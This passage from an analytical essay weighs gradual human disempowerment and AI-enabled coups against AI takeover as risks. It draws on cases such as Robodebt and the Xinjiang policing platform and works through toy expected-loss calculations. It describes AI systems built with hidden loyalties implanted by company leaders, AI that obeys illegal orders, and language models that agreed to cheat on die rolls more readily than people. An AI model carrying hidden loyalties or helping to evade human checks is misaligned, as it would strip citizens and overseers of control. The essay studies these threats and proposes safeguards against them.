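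Robodebt gives some support to the point about advisers, since officials set aside correct legal advice. But that advice was inconvenient to people who expected to gain from the scheme. Leaders would probably give more attention to a warning that they were about to lose power themselves.

Davidson also tried to build the best version of the paper's case. In his version, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies gradually stop selling AI that says unwelcome things, and eventually deceive themselves as well, so even their owners have no truthful adviser left. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted it, because AI has to be truthful about anything customers can check, and companies would have good reason to keep a truthful version for themselves.

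### Whom would a government's AI serve?

Davidson assumed that people with formal power over the state would keep real power over it. One of the authors replied that AI inside an institution will serve the institution, not the people who nominally run it. He thinks the head of a large state or company often serves it more than they control it. If the US government's AI served the government as a whole, presidents would end up approving decisions they no longer shaped. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and he expected both citizens and the state to fight that.

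Davidson asked in return why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would not protect its people, since protecting them is one of the state's formal purposes.

Presenting the choice as one between a leaderless state and a dictatorship leaves out the usual arrangement in a democracy, in which civil servants follow the law and ministers can change policy within it. AI systems could work under the same arrangement, provided that ministers, judges and legislators could still change what the systems do in practice. South Africa's difficulty in changing its grant checks is a mild warning that this may be hard.

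### How did kings lose their power?

The same author gave the British monarchy as an example of formal power that stopped being real. The government does many things in the king's name that he does not decide. Some readers in the discussion disputed what this history shows.

One reply was that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament, and the French executed Louis XVI. British monarchs peacefully gave up their remaining power only after these events. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others.

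Another reply gave more credit to ideas. The best writers were mostly commoners, and kings and aristocrats who read them were sometimes persuaded to share power. AI that produced most of the world's books and films might persuade people to give up power in a similar way. But the French court put up with Voltaire partly because few royalists were as witty. AI could easily produce witty material for every side, so people could choose the side they liked. A third explanation was that medieval kings depended on their nobles, who needed a court to settle their disputes. Kings lost this justification for their rule once they tried to rule absolutely.

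All three explanations involve other people who wanted the king's power and got it. Gradual disempowerment has no equivalent of Parliament, unless AI systems or their owners fill that role. The example shows that an office can keep its titles and ceremonies long after losing its power, but it is weak evidence that everyone could lose power.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out resistance, and that their scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse but almost none that corrects it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be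 better at organising than earlier generations. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to go in different directions, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

This is a fair criticism. Courts, campaigners and journalists stopped several of the systems described earlier, and none of the scenarios gives them much of a role. But the textile workers did not stop the looms, and the screenwriters could strike effectively because studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the period after that need has gone. Like Christiano, they also think that countries that hold back would fall behind those that don't. So resistance is most likely to work early, while people still have something to withhold.

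### Replacing the people who could refuse

Taking power has always required the cooperation of many people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could change this. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, delay or leak. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed him, but the public learned from the refusals that something was wrong.

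The arithmetic of such refusals is simple. Suppose an order needs n people, and each has an independent chance r of refusing. Then

chance that nobody refuses = (1 − r)ⁿ

If copies of one AI system replace these people and all react the same way, the chance is 1 − r, however many copies there are.

| Number needed | Nobody refuses: people, 5% each | Nobody refuses: copies of one AI, 5% |
|---|---|---|
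| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

Real people do not decide independently. Soldiers watch what others do, and coup leaders often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, so the true figures for people are higher than those in the table. The reasoning behind the last column also applies to refusal. If designers train the system to refuse illegal orders reliably, every copy will refuse, which would be a stronger check than any army provides today.

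Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which the system could fail to refuse:

1. It is openly loyal to one leader. An army might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order.
2. It is secretly loyal to somebody. The head of an AI company could have its AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones, including those that the army buys.
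3. A few people have AI far better than anyone else's. They could hack into military systems, design weapons in secret or plan a political campaign against which opponents had no comparable help.

A coup would not require a fully automated army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small groups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene, so anyone planning a coup with AI would also have to keep other forces out of it.

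People could lose control of their institutions even without military AI. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, such as the power to prosecute every minor offence. With enough AI, a leader could use these powers selectively against opponents. He could also replace officials in bodies that are supposed to check him, such as an election commission.

Davidson and colleagues think a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could stay in power indefinitely, because the AI systems could go on pursuing his goals into the distant future. Dictators usually have to keep their generals and police chiefs loyal, and these people sometimes overthrow them. This ruler could use AI to replace even the people who helped him take power. Strikes and civil disobedience would also do little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

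### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments and AI companies agree on rules before AI can give serious help with a coup. They say AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security measures or insert secret loyalties. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would need to pass through several officials. Governments should not use AI for partisan purposes, and armies should not rely on a single supplier to develop their AI.

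Companies would then have to enforce these rules in the systems themselves. Several independent teams would try to make a system break the rules, and auditors would search it and its training data for hidden loyalties. Security would have to be good enough to stop even a company's chief executive from tampering with the system. Companies would also log how staff use powerful systems and review the logs, because a request that looks innocent on its own may be part of a suspicious pattern.

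The third kind of safeguard is to spread power more widely. Companies would disclose what their most capable systems can do and share access to them with auditors, legislators and others, so that no small group had a monopoly on them. Davidson and colleagues advise against combining all advanced AI development in one government project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

A determined head of state could remove some of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that others, such as the terms of a contract with a supplier, would be hard for a leader to remove alone. They also think many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing the opportunity could prevent most attempts.

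Buying military systems from several suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to. If every supplier builds its products with the same AI, a hidden loyalty in that AI could end up in all of those products. Creel and Hellman raise a similar concern about hiring tools from different vendors.

The hardest problem is deciding when a machine should refuse an order. Military AI has traditionally followed instructions and left questions of law to its human operators. The proposed safeguards require it to judge whether an order is legal, even during a constitutional crisis in which courts and politicians disagree. A system that can refuse a president's illegal order might also wrongly refuse a legal one, and Christiano's scenario of an army that ignores its leaders begins similarly. Keeping enough human soldiers and officials in important positions would avoid some of this difficulty. Kulveit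 and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

### Which steps have already happened?

Today's automated systems illustrate several parts of these arguments.

| Step in the argument | Closest example so far | What has no precedent |
|---|---|---|
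| An institution removes staff who could object | Robodebt stopped officers from reading each file | A whole government or army without such staff |
| Machines obey where people would refuse | Language models agreed to cheat on die rolls far more often than people did | Machines carrying out a coup |
| A state can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need them | Some oil-funded states | A state that lives on AI and needs few workers or soldiers |
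| Institutions pursue a measure instead of its purpose | SASSA counted ended grants as savings | Measures so complex that nobody can correct them |
| Leaders keep their titles but lose control | British monarchs, who lost it to other people | Leaders who lose it to an AI system |

The cases also show that human staff are a weaker check than either argument suggests. Robodebt went ahead despite objections from staff, and police in Xinjiang acted on the computer's lists. Removing the ability to refuse matters less in institutions where few people refuse or where managers ignore those who do.

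But Xinjiang's authorities still had to hire large numbers of officers, and the Australian government ended Robodebt's income averaging with an announcement. In all of these cases, the people in charge could change or stop the system, and the main obstacles were their own interests, contracts and budgets. None of them shows software resisting an order to stop, or an institution that could ignore people because it worked well enough without them.

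## Is this a primary AI risk or a secondary one?

"Primary" and "secondary" have no standard definition in writing about AI risk, and people who disagree about the ranking are often measuring different things. A risk can deserve priority because it is large, because solving other problems would not solve it, or because work on it can't wait. These reasons lead to three tests:

1. Size: could it cause a loss comparable to an AI takeover?
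2. Independence: would it remain if every system did what its operators wanted?
3. Urgency: does work on it have to start now?

The tests can give different results for the same case. Robodebt does well on independence, because the program did exactly what officials told it to do, but the loss was far smaller than a takeover would cause.

### Could the loss be as large as a takeover?

The documented harms, such as Robodebt and the strike on the school in Minab, are much smaller than those of a takeover, which could kill or subjugate everyone. Automated institutions could cause a comparable loss only if people permanently lost control of them, whether gradually or through a coup.

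Some writers would not call even that existential. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the term mainly for human extinction, though it notes that philosophers also include permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts permanent disempowerment as existential even if people remain numerous and well off, and adds that assessing it requires a value judgment about which forms of influence matter. Someone who mainly values comfort and safety will think a pleasant but powerless future is far better than extinction, while someone who values self-government may see less difference.

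Automated institutions could also make an AI takeover easier. Some people who doubt that AI could take over, including Blake Richards and his co-authors, point out that a superintelligent system would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy ran without them, and that it could do mass physical harm only if it had access to weapons. They think these limits would give people chances to stop it. On that view, each factory, power grid or army that hands its work to AI reduces people's ability to stop such a system.

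Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these checkpoints would stop a superintelligent system, which could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and persuade others to give it what it needed. If so, automated institutions add little to the danger from a superintelligence, but they would matter more for a weaker misaligned system that could not get such access by itself. The effect on coups is clearer, because a leader who has already replaced soldiers and officials with obedient software needs fewer people to cooperate.

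### Would it remain if AI did what it was told?

In several of the worst cases, the software did what its operators wanted. The police platform in Xinjiang found people the authorities wanted to detain, and Cigna's system let doctors refuse claims in bulk, as the company intended. Horizon, by contrast, had bugs, but people went to prison only because the Post Office prosecuted them using the system's figures.

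Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explain why such cases are easy to overlook. People often sort AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in an unintended way, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that this directs attention to the last step before the harm, so the remedies are better engineering, ethical guidelines, and punishment for the person responsible. The causes often lie further back, in the incentives and pressures on everyone involved, which they call the structure of the situation.

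A system can contribute to a disaster while working as designed and without anyone misusing it. The European railways before the First World War may be an example. Their interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, and some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a continental war, though others dispute this.

The other example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one might make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

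Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing whether a risk is structural by asking whether it would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Medicare's WISeR trial fits the structural description well, because replacing one manager at a contractor would not change a payment rule that rewards refusals. Robodebt fits it less well, because an honest budget proposal in 2015 might have stopped the scheme, even though the demand for savings would have outlasted any one official.

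This is a good argument against sorting AI risks into only two categories, but it does not show that structural risks are large. It can also make it too easy to excuse people like the officials who misled colleagues and the Ombudsman over Robodebt.

Some later classifications do include structural risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives gradual loss of control its own category, as an unintentional risk that involves many agents. The underlying hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, which is hard to eliminate because most people want it. The paper concludes that much of the mitigation has to come later in the causal chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

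### Does it reduce to other AI risks?

Tom Davidson makes the best-developed case for a secondary ranking. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He therefore treats it as a useful way of looking at misalignment and power concentration rather than as an important risk of its own. He accepts that all humans could lose power even if researchers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

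The factor of ten is a guess. Davidson gives no calculation for it. He wrote his notes after a couple of days with the paper and describes them as very rough.

Davidson's claim that gradual disempowerment reduces to misalignment depends heavily on what "aligned" means. One of the paper's authors replied that the word could mean that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He argued that gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment in that sense. If "aligned" instead means that a system does what humanity would want after full reflection, almost any bad outcome involving AI counts as misalignment, and Davidson's claim becomes nearly true by definition. Robodebt's program was aligned only in the first, narrower sense.

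Davidson answered that if AI were aligned in the narrow sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. The disagreement is about how well competition, ownership and elections would work with obedient AI, and past cases can't settle it.

Another of the paper's authors objected that Davidson had set the bar too high, arguing that a risk is worth working on if it is plausible enough, even if it is less likely than takeover. Davidson accepted this and qualified his summary.

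Reducing the risk to power concentration seems a weaker argument for ranking it low. If automated institutions let a few people control everyone else, classifying that outcome as "power concentration" does not make it less serious. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing if most people lose power while those who own capital and control AI keep it. He also recognises that this differs from a deliberate seizure of power, since the elite could let markets and competition take their course. Requiring several officers to approve a military order would help against a coup, but it would do nothing for workers who lose their bargaining power or claimants who can't reach an official.

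Solving alignment might even increase this danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to dominate humanity. If it is fully aligned, it pursues human goals, which gives whoever controls it more power than any previous technology could. The paper expresses doubt that any human can be trusted with that much power. A misaligned system of that strength could be at least as bad, which is a reason to work on both alignment and misuse.

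### Can the work wait?

Separately from his argument about likelihood, Davidson argues that most work on gradual problems can wait. By the time an AI takeover or coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful systems or people would be resisting. A gradual problem leaves time to learn how it works, and people could use much better AI to help solve it.

This has worked before. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points to the 2010 "Flash Crash" in share prices, in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

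But a market crash is sudden and visible on traders' screens, while the failures of automated institutions have been much harder to see. Robodebt continued for almost five years after the first internal legal warning, and Horizon's faults did damage for much longer. The same essay acknowledges that regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because it is hard to attribute harm to a particular product. Harm from a refused benefit or job application is hard to attribute for the same reason.

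Waiting can also make a system harder to change. Jedlička uses railway history to show how early choices become fixed. Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Sunk costs and the need to coordinate, more than technical merit, can keep such a choice in place. South Africa's online-only grant system became hard to replace in much the same way.

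On balance, waiting makes sense for some kinds of work but not for others. Nobody can design a detailed tax system today for an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, and a later attempt would have more evidence to draw on. But an agency can easily put an exit clause in a contract before signing it, or keep some staff who can decide cases by hand. These protections are much harder to add after the agency has closed its offices.

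### What courts, better policy and better AI can do

The record of courts and legislatures is a reason to rank this risk lower. A Dutch court ended SyRI, and Australian recipients won compensation on top of their refunds. These are ordinary remedies that required no new AI research.

These remedies were also slow, taxpayers paid for them, and they could not help people who had already died. In South Africa, the government's appeal suspended a ruling that had gone almost entirely against it. Above all, the remedies need independent courts and a government that obeys them, which people in Xinjiang did not have. So a country with strong courts can reasonably treat most wrongful automated decisions as a matter for ordinary law. This is much less reassuring if a government uses AI to make the courts irrelevant.

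A related objection is that bad policy caused most of the harm in cases such as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. On this view, governments should write better rules rather than treat these failures as an AI problem.

Swoboda and colleagues respond to a similar argument, that AI endangers people only in combination with human failings, so society should work on the failings. They reply that if every disaster counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide where to put resources. The same applies here, since somebody's decision lies behind nearly every harmful use of a tool. It is more useful to ask how much the tool changed the damage a bad decision could do. In Robodebt, automation greatly increased the damage by spreading the mistake to far more cases than officers could have handled.

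Finally, handing decisions to good AI could be an improvement. Davidson thinks not handing over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Some evidence supports him, since the best algorithms rank defendants by risk better than most judges do. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical about how far this can go. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they deny that AGI offers the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

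Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate making decisions from controlling how they are made. A benefits agency could let software decide every claim while people kept the power to hear appeals, change the rules and replace the software. Davidson's strongest claims assume strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Until we have that evidence, a reversible handover offers most of the benefit with much less danger.

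### The view that AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would rank these risks high for a different reason. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so because organisations had to change how they worked before they could use them well. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

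In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list other risks that are large without being catastrophic, including entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule. If AI is normal technology, they write, these become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". But they think such risks are unlikely to be existential. Their ranking therefore depends mostly on their doubts about AI takeover, and someone who finds takeover likely could accept everything else they say about institutions and still put this risk second.

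Their reassurance rests partly on the argument that organisations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones, so a system that follows instructions too literally would fail early. This doesn't fit well with the earlier cases of Robodebt and HMRC's travel check, which show that institutions under pressure to save money do not always wait for a system to prove itself.

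They also report that most of about 50 systems that make decisions by predicting people's behaviour use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They take this as evidence that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. That is probably right about advanced AI, but it gives little reassurance here, because even a program that only calculates averages can do serious harm. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where competition between countries gives the strongest reason to adopt quickly.

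Narayanan and Kapoor see a conflict between the remedies for takeover and those for ordinary misuse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Spreading AI widely would disperse power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks whose form nobody can predict. They also support transparency because it helps against both dangers.

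The view has since become more explicit about institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They treat alignment as one of several defences and call resilience the most neglected.

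This position gives institutional risks a high priority without relying on a scenario of human extinction. It depends on organisations continuing to change slowly even when AI can do much of the work of changing them. If AI removes that delay, the case for treating takeover as remote weakens, and institutions would also have less time to correct their own systems.

### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

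Some critics think the usual ranking is itself harmful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. *Future Shock* describes how Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied two days later, warning that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from present harms such as the exploitation of workers. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

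In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that studies automated decisions, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which asked for more research whenever the evidence went against them. AI executives, he argues, instead talk about enormous future dangers, so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to manage the technology. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, adopted the language of extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules for AI companies, and months later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

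That order of events suggests a causal link but does not show one. Pressure from businesses that dislike regulation could explain the weakening without any talk of extinction. The law the EU adopted in 2024 still covered benefits, hiring and policing. The 2023 letter does not fit the charge neatly either, because it also asked for audits, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which would help people whom automated systems treat wrongly today.

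Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a more careful version of the charge. They accept that long-term risks matter, but argue that the usual way of comparing them with present harms makes the present harms look negligible. They also cite funding for AI safety research, including $336 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. This shows that the field is well funded, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to people fighting wrongful benefit decisions.

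Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim step by step and found it largely unsupported. California's governor, for example, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. They accept that some trade-offs are possible, since removing bias from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not entirely neutral, but the examples are easy to check.

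The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

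The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which every group considered more likely than existential ones. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within chance.

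This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs, at least in the short term. It has little bearing on AlgorithmWatch's charge, which concerns legislators, companies and funders. Ministers have limited time for AI and foundations have limited budgets, while survey participants can rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. So the charge fails for public opinion and remains unproven for policy and funding.

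### How the ranking depends on permanence

People who agree about most of the facts can still rank this risk differently, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose we consider the next 1,000 years and measure each loss in years of everything people value, so that losing half of it for ten years counts as five years. The expected loss is the chance of an event, times the share of value lost each year, times the number of years the loss lasts.

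| Event | Chance | Value lost each year | Duration | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 2% | 100% | 1,000 years | 20 years |
| People lose control of their institutions, then regain it | 10% | 50% | 40 years | 2 years |
| People lose control of their institutions for good | 10% | 50% | 1,000 years | 50 years |
| Wrongful automated decisions continue for 40 years | 100% | 0.5% | 40 years | 0.2 years |

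The second and third rows differ only in how long the loss lasts. If people recover after 40 years, the expected loss is a tenth of that from a takeover. If they never recover, it is two and a half times as large.

In reality, nobody would know in advance whether the loss was permanent. Let q be the chance that it is. Then

expected loss = 10% × 50% × [1,000q + 40(1 − q)]

This equals the 20 years for a takeover when q is 37.5%. With these numbers, someone who thinks a loss of control would probably be permanent should rank it above takeover, while someone who expects people to recover three times out of four should rank it below.

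The 10% chance is deliberately high, which favours a primary ranking. If the chance is instead 0.2%, a tenth of the figure for takeover and in line with Davidson's guess, even a permanent loss comes to only one year in expectation. That is far below the expected loss from takeover but five times that from ordinary wrongful decisions. Davidson's guess covers only cases in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment, so it should not be used as the chance that a few people end up in control.

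Müller and Spielkamp call such calculations false precision, because the probabilities are personal judgments about events that have never happened. The result also depends heavily on the choice of 1,000 years. With a horizon of 10,000 years, both permanent losses grow tenfold and the harm from wrongful decisions does not change. They add that some wrongs, such as violations of basic rights, should not be outweighed by benefits elsewhere. They also suggest an effect that such calculations may miss, in which violations of rights weaken democracy and a weakened democracy can't cooperate against larger threats. They say this needs more empirical research, but if it is right, today's harms deserve more weight than the last row gives them.

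Even someone who accepts the table should not divide money in proportion to its last column, because spending should depend on how much of each risk additional money can remove. Suppose $10 million would remove either one ten-thousandth of the takeover risk, saving 0.002 years, or 5% of the harm from wrongful decisions, saving 0.01 years. The money would do five times as much good on wrongful decisions, although the table puts the expected loss from takeover a hundred times higher.
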